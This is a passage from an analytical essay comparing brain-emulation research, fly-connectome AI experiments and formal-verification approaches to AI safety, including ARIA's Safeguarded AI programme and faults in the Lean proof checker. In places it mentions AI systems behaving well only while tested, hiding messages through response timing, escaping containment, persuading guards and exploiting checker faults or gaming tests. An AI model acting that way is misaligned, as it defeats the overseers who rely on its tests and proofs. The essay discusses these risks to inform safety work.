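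Cortex AI is supposed to run on 20 to 50 watts, about as much as a laptop. The human brain uses roughly 20. Flourish says a single server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a brain, which would be about 600 watts. According to the 2026 memo on emulation, one upload would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips. At 600 watts each, they would draw 6 to 24 megawatts, at least a hundred thousand times Flourish's target. To meet that target, Flourish can't simulate a brain in detail. It has to work out which details matter and leave out the rest, which makes it a clear example of neuromorphic AI.

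Deutscher reports that Flourish also hopes to put a "model that can learn continuously" on consumer devices. Lasting learning is the main ability that current brain models lack, and Flourish is directly trying to add it.

Flourish had no product at launch, and Tech Times noted that it had not shown a working system and that the brain may not have a single core algorithm to find. The company appears to have released no results since. It reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years, well over a decade before Schons's guess for the first human emulation. Start-ups often miss such dates, but even with a long delay, brain-inspired AI would arrive before emulation, as participants in the 2011 workshop feared.

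Success would also make a treaty to halt AI development harder to enforce. Inspectors can find a data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts, but they would have much more trouble finding an equally capable system that runs on a laptop's power supply, at least if training it also took little power.

### A complete fly to experiment on

Whether Flourish's bet is good depends on whether brain data can make AI more capable, and most of the direct evidence comes from fruit flies. The newest map covers the brain and nerve cord of an adult male. Januszewski and Jain (2026) report in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map* that it contains more than 166,000 neurons of 11,691 types. The earlier complete map, of a female's brain, had about 140,000. The human brain has roughly half a million times as many neurons as the new map.

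Anyone can download the new map's connections as a 1.1-gigabyte file. Within weeks of the final paper in September, hobbyists had connected simulated fly brains to the video game Doom and to Bitcoin trading. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) explains why these demonstrations prove little. The programmer has to fill in what any wiring map leaves out and decide what the fly "sees" and which activity counts as pressing a button, which means that much of the skill on display may be the programmer's.

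Two earlier experiments used fly data more carefully, though to understand flies and not to improve AI. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp et al., 2024) built a network with the connections of the fly's visual system and trained it on a visual task. Its artificial neurons then responded much like the real neurons in the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. The software version that later researchers have used contains 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections, but training adjusts only 734 numbers because many connections share the same settings. Adjusting so few numbers was enough, which suggests that the wiring already carries a good deal of information about what each neuron does.

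*Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour* (Cowley, Calhoun et al., 2024) started from behaviour instead. Experimenters had disturbed more than a dozen types of neuron in flies and recorded how the flies' behaviour changed. The team trained an artificial network to reproduce those changes when its matching units were disturbed. This "knockout training" produced a one-to-one match between the network's units and real neurons.

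Both teams applied AI methods to neuroscience and judged their networks by how well they matched a fly. Neither experiment was designed to show whether a fly's wiring would help build better AI.

### Does the wiring help?

Yu, Qin and colleagues (2025) began to test that more directly in *Biological Processing Units*. They built a network from the wiring of a fly larva's brain, with about 3,000 neurons and 65,000 connections. They left every connection at its natural strength and trained only the layers that fed information in and read answers out. The network recognised 98% of handwritten digits, against 97% for a simple artificial network with the same number of trainable parameters. On small colour photographs, it scored 58% against 52%.

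The simple network had a fixed random layer in place of the larva's brain and contained no loops, so the advantage might come from having loops at all rather than from the larva's particular ones. The chess results are also hard to interpret. After training on 10,000 games, one version solved about 60% of puzzles, nearly ten times the rate of the team's comparison models, which were transformers, the design behind today's language models. But the larva's network received each position as a diagram that already marked the possible moves and whether they were legal. Another version solved 91.7% and beat a larger transformer, but it had help from a conventional search program that looked six moves ahead.

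One of this study's senior researchers, Joshua Vogelstein of Johns Hopkins University, co-founded Flourish, according to *Flourish AI*, a profile on the jobs website Simplify. His brother Jacob, who also worked on the study, works for Catalio, one of Flourish's investors. Yu and colleagues say their ultimate goal is to use brain maps, eventually including a human one, to build more capable AI. Critics of emulation can therefore point to researchers who want to use brain maps this way.

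A fairer test compares the fly's real wiring with a scrambled version that has the same neurons but shuffled connections. Researchers train both in the same way. If the real wiring does better, its arrangement must be contributing something. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (Cho, Kang and Kim, 2026) reports this test on the new male map. The researchers kept the number of connections into and out of each neuron but moved more than 99% of the connections. They then trained the strength of all 25.6 million connections on two tasks that no fly has faced.

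One task was adding whole numbers with totals up to 100. In the other, the network received signals through the fly's leg sensors, such as strong pressure on one leg followed by weak movement of another, and had to match them to English descriptions written with a 100-word vocabulary. A match counted only if the network also matched the same events in reverse order.

*Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, 2026) combined the female map with a model of the fly's eye and tested whether the result could tell circles from stars. In the scrambled networks, each neuron kept its number of outgoing connections, but those connections could go anywhere in the brain.

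| Task | Fly wiring | Scrambled wiring | Guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition, Cho and colleagues | 92.8% | 67.9% | 0.5% |
| Describing leg signals, Cho and colleagues | 61.6% | 44.2% | 16.7% |
| Circles or stars, Correig-Fraga and colleagues | 64% | 70% | 50% |

The two studies may disagree partly because they let signals travel for different numbers of steps. In a real fly, most connections are short, so a signal takes several steps to cross the brain. Correig-Fraga and colleagues read out the answer after only three steps, which favours scrambled networks with many long connections. In the addition task, Cho and colleagues let signals circulate for 64 steps, long enough for the fly's local loops to affect the result.

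The fly's network did better against scrambled networks at recognising shapes when those networks had to keep the same mix of short and long connections. Correig-Fraga and colleagues take this as a sign that evolution found an efficient design for an animal that can support only limited wiring. That might interest a company whose main promise is low power use. But the team also tested networks with the same total length of wiring as the fly's, divided among fewer, longer connections, and these still outperformed it.

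An earlier study, *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026), also gives reason for caution. It found almost no difference between real fly wiring and a random network on a motion task when both started from the same untrained settings. Dhiman had first found a large advantage for the fly wiring, with an error of 0.514 after five training steps against 0.698 for the random network, but both networks had started from settings already trained on the fly's wiring. The fly network also seemed to need less activity for the task, until Dhiman compared it with a network that kept each neuron's number of connections.

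This doesn't settle the matter either, because Dhiman stopped after five or ten training steps and might have missed an advantage that appears later. The stricter scrambling also left at least two-thirds of the original wiring intact, since it made only 250,000 swaps, each involving two connections, in a network of 1.5 million connections. Cho's team scrambled far more thoroughly and trained for much longer, so their result is the best evidence so far that the arrangement of a fly's neurons can help with an unrelated task.

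The study by Cho and colleagues is still far from showing that fly wiring can compete with good engineering. The weakest of the four fly networks got only 79% of its sums right, while a pocket calculator adds perfectly. The researchers also trained a conventional network with about as many adjustable connections but far fewer neurons. That network scored 8.7% on the language task, worse than guessing, so it is a poor stand-in for ordinary AI.

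*From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (Li, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test against a practical system. Its network borrows general features of the fly's visual system, such as separate channels for light and dark signals and repeated loops, rather than copying the connections one by one, and was trained by standard methods. On a standard test with 1,000 kinds of image, it identified 66.5%, against 69.3% for ResNet18, a small conventional network whose design dates from 2015. It had about a third as many parameters as ResNet18, but networks of this size needed about four times as many calculations per image. A smaller version did slightly better than ResNet18 on chest X-rays, 92.6% against 91.6%, with about a third of the calculations. These are respectable results for a new design, but they don't put fly-inspired vision ahead of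 the best conventional systems, and without a scrambled version for comparison, nobody can tell how much the features borrowed from the fly contributed.

So brain maps have not yet improved the most capable AI, as far as is publicly known. But nearly all these experiments tested only wiring. Researchers usually trained the networks with ordinary machine learning methods, and Cho and colleagues left out the fly's chemical signals, the timing of its neurons and its natural way of learning. If the most valuable thing AI can take from the brain is how it learns, which is roughly what Flourish is betting, then disappointing results from wiring alone are only weak evidence against that bet.

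### What AI has taken from neuroscience before

The longer history is mixed. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a neuron as a simple logical switch, and artificial neural networks descend from that idea. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in a cat's visual cortex that respond to edges in particular places. Their finding inspired Kunihiko Fukushima's 1980 layered vision network, a forerunner of the convolutional networks that later transformed image recognition.

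In both cases, engineers took a rough idea from biology and improved it by trial and error, without needing a wiring map. The transformer, which matters more to present AI than either, came from work on machine translation in 2017 and owed little to discoveries about neurons. Some ideas have moved from AI to neuroscience. In the 1990s, for example, neuroscientists used a reinforcement learning algorithm to explain the activity of dopamine cells.

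The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) is an interview with David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs while also holding a post at Stanford. It describes how neuroscience and AI began together and then diverged, and suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still yield insights for AI in the long term. Similarly, Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) suggests that the brain's great variety of cells could guide the design of better AI.

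Critics explain the recent drought by saying that neuroscience was not yet advanced enough. This has some support, because until a few years ago nobody could have trained a network on a complete map of an adult fly's brain. But the ideas that did pass into AI were simple, which gives some reason to doubt the hope that only a nearly finished emulation would be useful. In the male fly, about 30% of connections have a partner running the other way, compared with 0.5% in Cho's scrambled networks. If these two-way connections explain most of the fly's advantage, engineers could build them into any network without any further need for brain maps.

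### A buyer for partial results

Flourish is evidence for the critics' claim that somebody would use partial results. It has the money, a laboratory, and a co-founder who has already turned a brain map into an AI system. Before such companies existed, AI developers might have gone years without reading a paper on how neurons learn, but Flourish's business depends on reading such papers.

But the same firm is trying to make these discoveries itself, and to the extent that it would succeed, a safety-motivated project changes less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a company like Flourish, a published learning rule has a 10% chance of reaching AI developers and brings its use forward by ten years if it does. The expected acceleration is one year. With Flourish in business, the chance rises to 80%, but publication brings the rule's use forward only by the time Flourish would have needed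 to find it. If that is three years, the expected acceleration is 2.4 years, which is more than without Flourish. If it is one year, the expected acceleration is 0.8 years. On these numbers, Flourish's existence makes publication less harmful only if Flourish was within about 15 months of the same discovery.

Nobody outside Flourish knows how close it is to finding the algorithm it is looking for, but it doesn't seem likely to be only 15 months away, because the company is unproven and the algorithm may not exist. If Flourish did find the algorithm, it would have good commercial reasons to keep it from competitors, whereas an open emulation project would give the same algorithm to all of them at once.

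The argument that the work would happen anyway is much stronger for brain maps than for learning rules. The map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex that Byrnes pointed to, described in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, is free for anyone to use. Harvard University's *Fellow* (2025), a job advertisement, describes a project with Google, Princeton and others to map ten cubic millimetres, about 2% of a mouse's brain. These groups will keep mapping the cortex whether or not anyone funds emulation for safety reasons.

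Flourish could hardly do all this alone. At the prices the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023, Flourish's $500 million would pay for imaging a whole mouse brain but for only a small part of the hand correction. Flourish therefore has good reason to want others to develop cheaper methods. E11 Bio, a nonprofit that wants to make brain mapping affordable for mice and eventually humans, expects its technology to cut the cost a hundredfold. E11 Bio's job advertisement *Machine Learning Scientist* lists "neuro-inspired computing" among the fields this would transform, alongside treatments for brain disorders. A funder who pays for better mapping tools in the hope of safe uploads would also lower Flourish's costs.

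The project Byrnes prefers overlaps less with Flourish's work, because Flourish plans to study cortical columns and has much less reason to map the hypothalamus and brainstem. If companies are going to study the cortex regardless, a safety project that does the same would add little, but one that studies the brain's innate drives becomes more urgent.

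## Guaranteed safe AI: what a proof would and would not show

The main worry with provable safety is that people will trust a proof more than they should, rather than that AI companies will use the results, which is the main worry with brain research.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known plan. The paper's 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent AI researchers who have warned about the technology. It begins with the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways round its safety measures within a day of its release. A more capable system might also recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. The paper holds up bridge building as a model for AI. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better theory later brought the failure rate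 below 0.4% a decade.

Guaranteed safe AI relies on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a precise specification. Engineers already use it on some chips and aircraft controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend it to an AI system's effects on the world, using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the outputs against both and issues a certificate, which is a proof that other people can check. The AI can remain a black box because none of its outputs take effect until the verifier approves them.

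Each component can be more or less rigorous. A world model might be a simulator that nobody fully understands, or one that experts have derived from the laws of physics. A verifier might run a standard set of tests, or produce a proof short enough for a person to read. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades verifiers from 0 to 10 and treats only the top three levels as giving strong guarantees.

### A water plant with a certificate

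Water supply is one proposed use of guaranteed safe AI. Suppose an AI system decides every hour how much chlorine a treatment plant adds to its water. Too little lets germs survive, and too much is harmful to drink. The figures in this example are invented.

| Component | In the water plant |
| --- | --- |
| World model | The water loses 20–30% of its chlorine each hour. The sensor and the pump are each accurate to within 0.1 milligrams per litre. |
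| Safety specification | Chlorine stays between 1 and 4 milligrams per litre. |
| Verifier | Works out the highest and lowest levels that could follow from a proposed dose, and rejects the dose if either is outside the limits. |

Say the sensor reads 2.0, the true level could be anywhere from 1.9 to 2.1, and the AI proposes adding 0.8. If the true level is 2.1, the water loses 20% of that and the pump adds 0.9, the next level will be 2.58. If the true level is 1.9, the water loses 30% and the pump adds 0.7, it will be 2.03. Both are within the limits, so the verifier approves the dose. A dose of 2.5 could push the level to 4.28, so the verifier would reject it.

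The plant also needs a fallback for hours when the AI proposes nothing acceptable, and a steady dose of 0.5 works. If the level is between 1 and 4 now, an hour later it will be at most 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 = 3.8 and at least 0.7 × 1 + 0.4 = 1.1. That is still within the limits, so the same calculation applies to every later hour. The verifier therefore needs to check only one hour ahead, because the fallback can take over from any level within the limits.

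This proves that the chlorine never leaves the limits, provided that the model is right. Any guarantee of this kind has the same conditional form:

*If the model allows for everything that can really happen, and the specification counts every harm as a violation, then the chance of harm is no higher than the certified limit.*

The certified limit in this plant is zero. But nobody can be certain that both conditions hold, so a realistic estimate needs two more terms:

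chance of harm ≤ certified limit + chance that the model fails + chance of a harm the specification omits

A better verifier reduces only the first term. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the second. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system with a proof covering n steps will meet its specification in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million per hour, the chance that the chlorine leaves the limits during a year is below 0.9%. With the same proof but an ε of one in 10,000, the chance could be as high as 58%.

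Engineers have to estimate ε from evidence about the plant. Ten years of hourly records with no departure from the model would support a figure of only about one in 29,000 per hour, at 95% confidence, which still allows a 26% chance of a departure within a year. Engineers could support a lower figure by testing each part and using what they know of the physics, but they would still be relying partly on the kind of evidence that the authors consider inadequate on its own.

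### How a valid proof can miss the harm

After a storm, the river carries more organic matter, which uses up chlorine faster. Suppose the water now loses 60% of its chlorine each hour. With the fallback dose, the level settles at about 0.8, below the limit, and people fall ill. The proof is still valid, but the model it relies on did not account for storms.

A monitor that compares the sensor readings with the model's predictions could catch this problem, and Dalrymple and colleagues recommend one. But the fallback dose depends on the same faulty model, so the plant would need another response, such as closing the intake and calling an operator.

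Now suppose that the model is perfect. Chlorine also reacts with organic matter to form by-products, some of which may cause cancer. The specification covers only chlorine, so water full of by-products satisfies it, and the monitor detects nothing unusual. An AI told to kill as many germs as possible would make this worse by keeping the chlorine just under 4 all the time. The paper discusses this problem as an example of Goodhart's law. A measure may track what people care about in normal conditions but stop tracking it once a system optimizes hard for it. More capable systems therefore need more accurate specifications.

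The water plant is an easy case because the AI can affect the world only by choosing one number an hour. If it also wrote advice to the operators, the model would have to cover how people respond to what they read. The authors doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest allowing for a range of possible behaviour instead, but the wider the range, the less anyone can prove. A rule about chlorine is at level 3 on their scale for specifications, while a level 7 specification "completely encodes all things that humans might want".

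A proof also depends on its trusted base, which is everything it assumes is correct without proof, such as the proof checker, the compiler and the hardware. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware, and researchers have found faults in proof checkers.

### The case that only proof will hold

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that these difficulties are worth facing because nothing weaker than proof will control an AI far more capable than its makers. Such an AI might persuade its guards to help it, or find a flaw that every tester missed, but even it cannot do what is mathematically impossible. The paper therefore proposes that computer chips, drones and DNA synthesisers refuse any instruction that arrives without a proof of safety. A terrorist trying to release an engineered virus would then have to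 get past separate barriers to design the virus, make its DNA and fly the drone that spreads it.

People would not have to write these proofs or even understand them. Checking a proof is easy, even when finding it is extremely hard. A checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, takes about 300 lines of code. People could therefore accept a proof from an AI they did not trust.

In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk on the same plan, Tegmark describes how he and a colleague trained a neural network to add binary numbers, used an automated tool to turn what it had learned into ordinary code, and proved that the code adds any two numbers correctly. This shows that researchers can sometimes extract from a trained network a program that they can prove correct. But addition can be specified exactly, unlike "do no harm." Tegmark also proposes making it illegal to deploy AGI without quantitative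 safety bounds, much as drug companies may not sell medicines without evidence about side effects.

The claim that proof is the only option relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every case the axioms allow can be proved from them. A computer has a finite number of states, so if there is no proof that it is safe, there must be some way to make it unsafe. Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that a sufficiently powerful AI may well find that way, and that a malicious one would use it.

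This doesn't follow as easily as it seems, because a weakness can exist without anyone being able to exploit it. For example, no one can prove that a stranger will never log in to an account, since a stranger could guess the password. But if the password is a random string of 256 bits, a guess has about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of being right, and intelligence doesn't improve the odds. Tegmark and Omohundro could correctly answer that it would be good enough to prove the probability is this tiny, which is closer to what the 2024 proposal asks for. The theorem also applies only to the formal description of a computer, so a proof wouldn't rule out an AI overheating a chip, bribing an engineer or discovering an effect missing from the description.

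Other researchers have used mathematics to show the limits of proof. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. They define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, a trusted system as one that people assume to be safe, and AGI as a system that always matches or exceeds human ability. These definitions are very strict, since a single mistake makes a system unsafe. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, reports that even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking the meaning of its own outputs are NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. This may be less of an obstacle than it sounds, since engineers routinely check chip designs with programs that tackle an NP-complete problem,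 and the cases they meet in practice are often manageable.

### Can anyone model enough of the world?

The more serious objections concern the world model and the specification. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols rather than to the world. Engineers on NASA's Perseverance mission used formal verification to rule out design errors in part of the system that guided the rover's landing on Mars in 2021, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave roughly 80% of the risk in place.

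Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, answered its critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She agrees that every model differs from the world, but says that a model can be reliable without being exact. For example, it might specify only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Likewise, the water plant proof doesn't require the exact chlorine loss, only that the loss falls within the 20–30% range. For the same reason, Ammann argues, engineers don't need complete measurements of a system's starting state, the lack of which Dickson considers another obstacle. She adds that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit.

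Her answer is convincing for systems that engineers understand well. In less familiar settings, a range wide enough to be reliable may be too wide to be useful. If the water could lose anything from none to all of its chlorine in an hour, no dosing rule could keep the level between 1 and 4. The plant would have to add at least 1 milligram every hour in case all the chlorine disappeared, and a few hours without loss would push the level above 4.

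Dickson's main example is a DNA synthesiser with a proof that it will never make anything harmful. Predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating a body of about 36 trillion cells, perhaps for years. In 2022, a leading project simulated 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simple cell. Ammann replies that safety requires a much narrower calculation. A virus that cannot enter human cells cannot infect people, so researchers could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of a human cell, simulating a patch of membrane only 100 nanometres in radius. The test would wrongly forbid some useful gene therapies, which she accepts for the sake of caution.

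Ammann's test makes the problem much smaller, but it also shows how easily a specification can leave out a harm. A virus that wiped out wheat or cattle would pass, and so might a sequence that does damage when someone inserts it into human cells by another method, a danger Dickson mentions. A certificate that "this DNA cannot infect people" would be valuable as long as nobody took it to mean that the DNA is safe.

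Dickson also expects AI to help with proofs long before it helps with models and specifications, and thinks that AI able to do all three would arrive too late to be useful. Ammann expects AI assistants to soon draft models and suggest cases that people have overlooked, while human experts check the results. Finally, Dickson objects that someone with a valid proof cannot easily tell whether it describes the machine in front of them. Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie each certificate to a particular system, and using hardware that reveals tampering.

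### A bet on a demonstration

Zac Hatfield-Dodds is a sympathetic critic who was offered co-authorship of the 2024 proposal. He maintained Hypothesis, a tool that about a million programmers use to search for bugs. In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he first objects that even a small language model has billions of adjustable numbers, far more than verification tools can handle. Ammann largely agrees, but says that under the proposal the verifier checks the model's output, so it doesn't require proofs about the model's internals.

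Hatfield-Dodds thinks this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather researchers spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. He says proving DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied in a comment under Ammann's post that he and Tegmark had meant something simpler. A safety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the synthesiser cannot make anything else. That is a sensible use of formal verification, but their 2023 paper describes AI that would only produce biological designs "provably safe for humans", so the critics had reason to read it as a larger claim.

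He also disputes the idea that people could avoid dangerous AI agents by building only tools that solve well-defined problems. He expects machine learning to outperform explicit, verified software at many tasks. He points out that a user can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers. Omohundro replied that this danger is why verified barriers should stand between AI and the physical world.

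In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates use well-understood, closed systems to show that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of powerful general AI to show that it is important. He called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Ammann's post partly supports this complaint. She considers the approach unsuitable for chatbots, because safety in open-ended conversation seems too hard to specify. She recommends it for electrical grids and supply chains, and for extracting useful work from an AI too dangerous to talk to directly.

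For that last purpose, she suggests requiring a proof that the AI's answer is correct and that no other answer is. The AI could then only give the answer or refuse, so it would have almost no room to hide a message. A commenter pointed out that it could still send information through how long it took to respond, so the model would have to include that pathway too. Another commenter asked what share of economically valuable work has unique, provable answers. Nobody in the discussion offered an estimate, but if the share is small, companies will have strong reasons to let their AI work outside the barrier.

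A guarantee is conditional, and monitoring a system for surprises checks whether the guarantee's conditions still hold. Hatfield-Dodds therefore goes too far when he says that such monitoring would be pointless if anyone really believed in the guarantee.

### How a true certificate could cause harm

The danger begins when someone who did not write the specification has to act on the result. For example, an engineer could prove that an AI cannot copy itself out of a particular computer, and the company could then announce that its AI is provably contained. A minister who takes this to mean that the AI is safe could allow the company to sell it, or a manager could move the people who were monitoring it to other work.

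Suppose, with invented numbers, that human oversight removes half of a system's risk, and that a proof would remove a quarter of whatever risk remains. Oversight alone leaves 50% of the original risk, and adding the proof lowers that to 37.5%. If a company drops the oversight because it has the proof, 75% of the risk remains. Replacing oversight with the proof would leave less risk than oversight alone only if the proof removed more than half of the original risk.

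Nobody appears to have documented a case in which a formal proof led a company to release an advanced AI system too early or to watch it less closely. This absence is weak evidence that such proofs are safe to rely on, because no leading general-purpose model is known to have one. The nearest parallels come from computer security. Researchers had proved important security properties of the procedure devices use to join a WPA2 Wi-Fi network. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens attacked it by tricking devices into reinstalling a key they had already used. The proofs were valid but did not cover this step. The case doesn't show that anyone had abandoned other defences because of the proofs.

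If certificates for advanced AI do arrive, people may well read more into them than they prove. The word "guaranteed" encourages this, and one commenter who works on the approach called it a misnomer because the approach can provide only some of several imperfect layers of protection. Tegmark and Omohundro write that people who want an AGI that "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons" should impose those requirements and run only versions that provably meet them. Their advice is easy to remember, but no one knows how to write the requirements.

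Regulators may not be ready to tell a narrow certificate from a broad one. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists gaps in the regulation of AI, including defining harms and acceptable risks and independently verifying safety claims. While those gaps remain, a company could write its own specification and choose who checks the proof.

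Defenders can reply that companies will declare their systems safe with or without proofs. A list of tests that a model has passed is also easy to read too much into, and its assumptions usually go unstated. A regulator who receives a certificate can see and challenge its assumptions, as regulators do with nuclear power stations. Governments that distrust each other could check the same certificate. These advantages are real, but they do little for a minister who sees only the headline and doesn't examine the assumptions.

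### ARIA's change of course

In 2024, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to find out whether the approach works. David Dalrymple led it. The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024) described the plan for a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within set limits. ARIA wanted guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. It intended to have a working example in one field by the end of the programme, and hoped this would help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

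The work's three parts were mathematical tools, machine learning, and applications in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA planned to give £18 million to one non-profit organisation for the machine learning part. It offered up to five teams three and a half months of funding to write full proposals.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the award shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained why in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought that AI companies would soon develop most of the abilities the programme needed without its help, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant. He mentioned this to Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, and to ARIA's chief technology officer, who asked why they did not stop at once.

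A second change followed in 2026, when ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI* announced that the programme would hold no further funding round for physical applications and would concentrate on cybersecurity. ARIA had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to offer powerful AI than an open chat service. That plan assumed that developers might keep the most dangerous models off the open market, and ARIA said events had disproved this. Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

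In May 2026, Ammann published a revised plan in *Safeguarded AI*, under which the £18 million would go into the mathematical tools. She wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would instead try to make society more resilient. The new plan is easier to defend because verified software already has a good record. Verified components have withstood prolonged attacks by professional testers on real vehicles, including a helicopter with a crew. Water treatment is still one of many possible later uses.

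Both sides can find support in this history. As the advocates had predicted, AI made proofs easier, and it did so sooner than expected. But the programme has moved towards software, which is easiest to model, and away from the physical systems that Dickson thought too complex. ARIA's stated reasons were the pace of AI and the urgency of cyberattacks, so the move doesn't show that physical systems had proved too difficult. Still, the programme will now test the original idea less directly before it ends in 2027. The hope that everyone would route powerful AI through gatekeepers failed for political and commercial reasons that no proof could have changed.

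Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people must audit carefully. She also treats Dickson's question about whether a proof describes the actual machine as unsolved. The latest call for proposals, on a newer version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, asks teams to state what kinds of attack they are assuming and has independent testers try to break each verified system. The testing is a good precaution against reading too much into a proof, because the testers are free to attack the assumptions.

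ARIA, however, says that if its programme succeeds, people could safely use AI in fields that now need a human involved in every decision. Relaxing oversight is therefore one of the intended benefits of a certificate. At the water plant, that would be reasonable in fair weather, but the plant would still need the oversight during the storm.

### Tools that AI companies can train on

ARIA will release its tools for free, and it hopes that AI companies will train their models on them. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple called this a "win-win". A model that learns to write programs with proofs would make the tools more useful, and the tools would give companies hard new problems for training. He also argued that proofs are harder to cheat on than ordinary tests. A model can write code that passes the cases in a test and fails on everything else, but a proof has to cover every case.

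Training models with a proof checker would improve capabilities as well as safety. AI companies train models by rewarding correct answers, so a large supply of difficult problems that can be marked automatically is valuable to them. The resulting skill at long chains of exact reasoning might carry over to other work, including AI research. A proof checker rewards a model only for meeting the specification it receives, so if the specification is wrong, the model learns to satisfy the wrong specification more reliably.

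ARIA is unlikely to have much effect on how well AI writes proofs about software, because others are already working on this. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Fonseca, in *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, describes several startups with similar plans. One of them, &Truth, involves Clark Barrett, a co-author of the 2024 proposal. Without ARIA, AI companies would still have had plenty of proofs to train on. This weakens both the case that ARIA's software tools are dangerous and the case that they are needed.

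ARIA's contribution to world models could be larger. It wants a common language in which AI agents can describe power grids, epidemics and supply chains, including what is uncertain about them, and few companies seem to be building anything so general. An AI that can accurately predict how its actions affect a power grid is easier to verify, but it is also better at planning an attack on one. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise how closely safety and capability overlap here, and remark that an accurate, understandable model of human behaviour would itself amount to AGI.

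Byrnes judges brain research by whether AGI builders need the result anyway, and this test also helps to separate ARIA's projects. Companies will want better proof-writing and world models whatever ARIA does. They have less reason to build tools that help a regulator find the missing by-product in a water plant's specification. ARIA is also funding both such tools and research on how the people a system affects should decide what its specification contains. That work would do little to make AI more capable, and it deals with the part of a guarantee that no verifier can check.

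## Verified software and the Lean proof checker: where proofs failed in 2026

The best evidence about how safety proofs might fail comes from mathematics and ordinary software. There was plenty of it in 2026 because AI models became good at writing long proofs and at finding faults in the programs that check them.

Much of the evidence concerns Lean, a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check step by step. Mathematicians use it to prove theorems, and engineers use it to verify software.

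### One small program that everything depends on

Lean's users rarely write out every logical step. They give instructions such as "simplify this", and large, complicated programs turn those into a complete proof. Nobody has to trust these programs, because Lean passes the finished proof to its kernel, a much smaller program that checks each step against the rules of Lean's logic. If a larger program produces an invalid proof, the kernel should reject it.

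This design concentrates the risk in the kernel. Anyone who gets it to accept one false statement can then prove anything. Suppose it accepts a proof that 0 = 1. An "or" statement is true if either half is true, so it follows that "0 = 1, or this program has no security holes". But the kernel will also accept the ordinary proof that 0 does not equal 1, which rules out the first half and so proves that the program has no security holes. The same steps work for any claim, and every step after the first is valid.

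Such a fault in the kernel doesn't make existing theorems false. A proof written in good faith is unlikely to use the one step that the kernel gets wrong, so for years these faults mattered little. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) that AI models then became very good at finding faults. As the models wrote more and longer proofs, people began to wonder whether one might look for a fault instead of proving the theorem.

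### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture says that every starting number eventually leads to 1, and mathematicians had tested a huge range of numbers without finding an exception.

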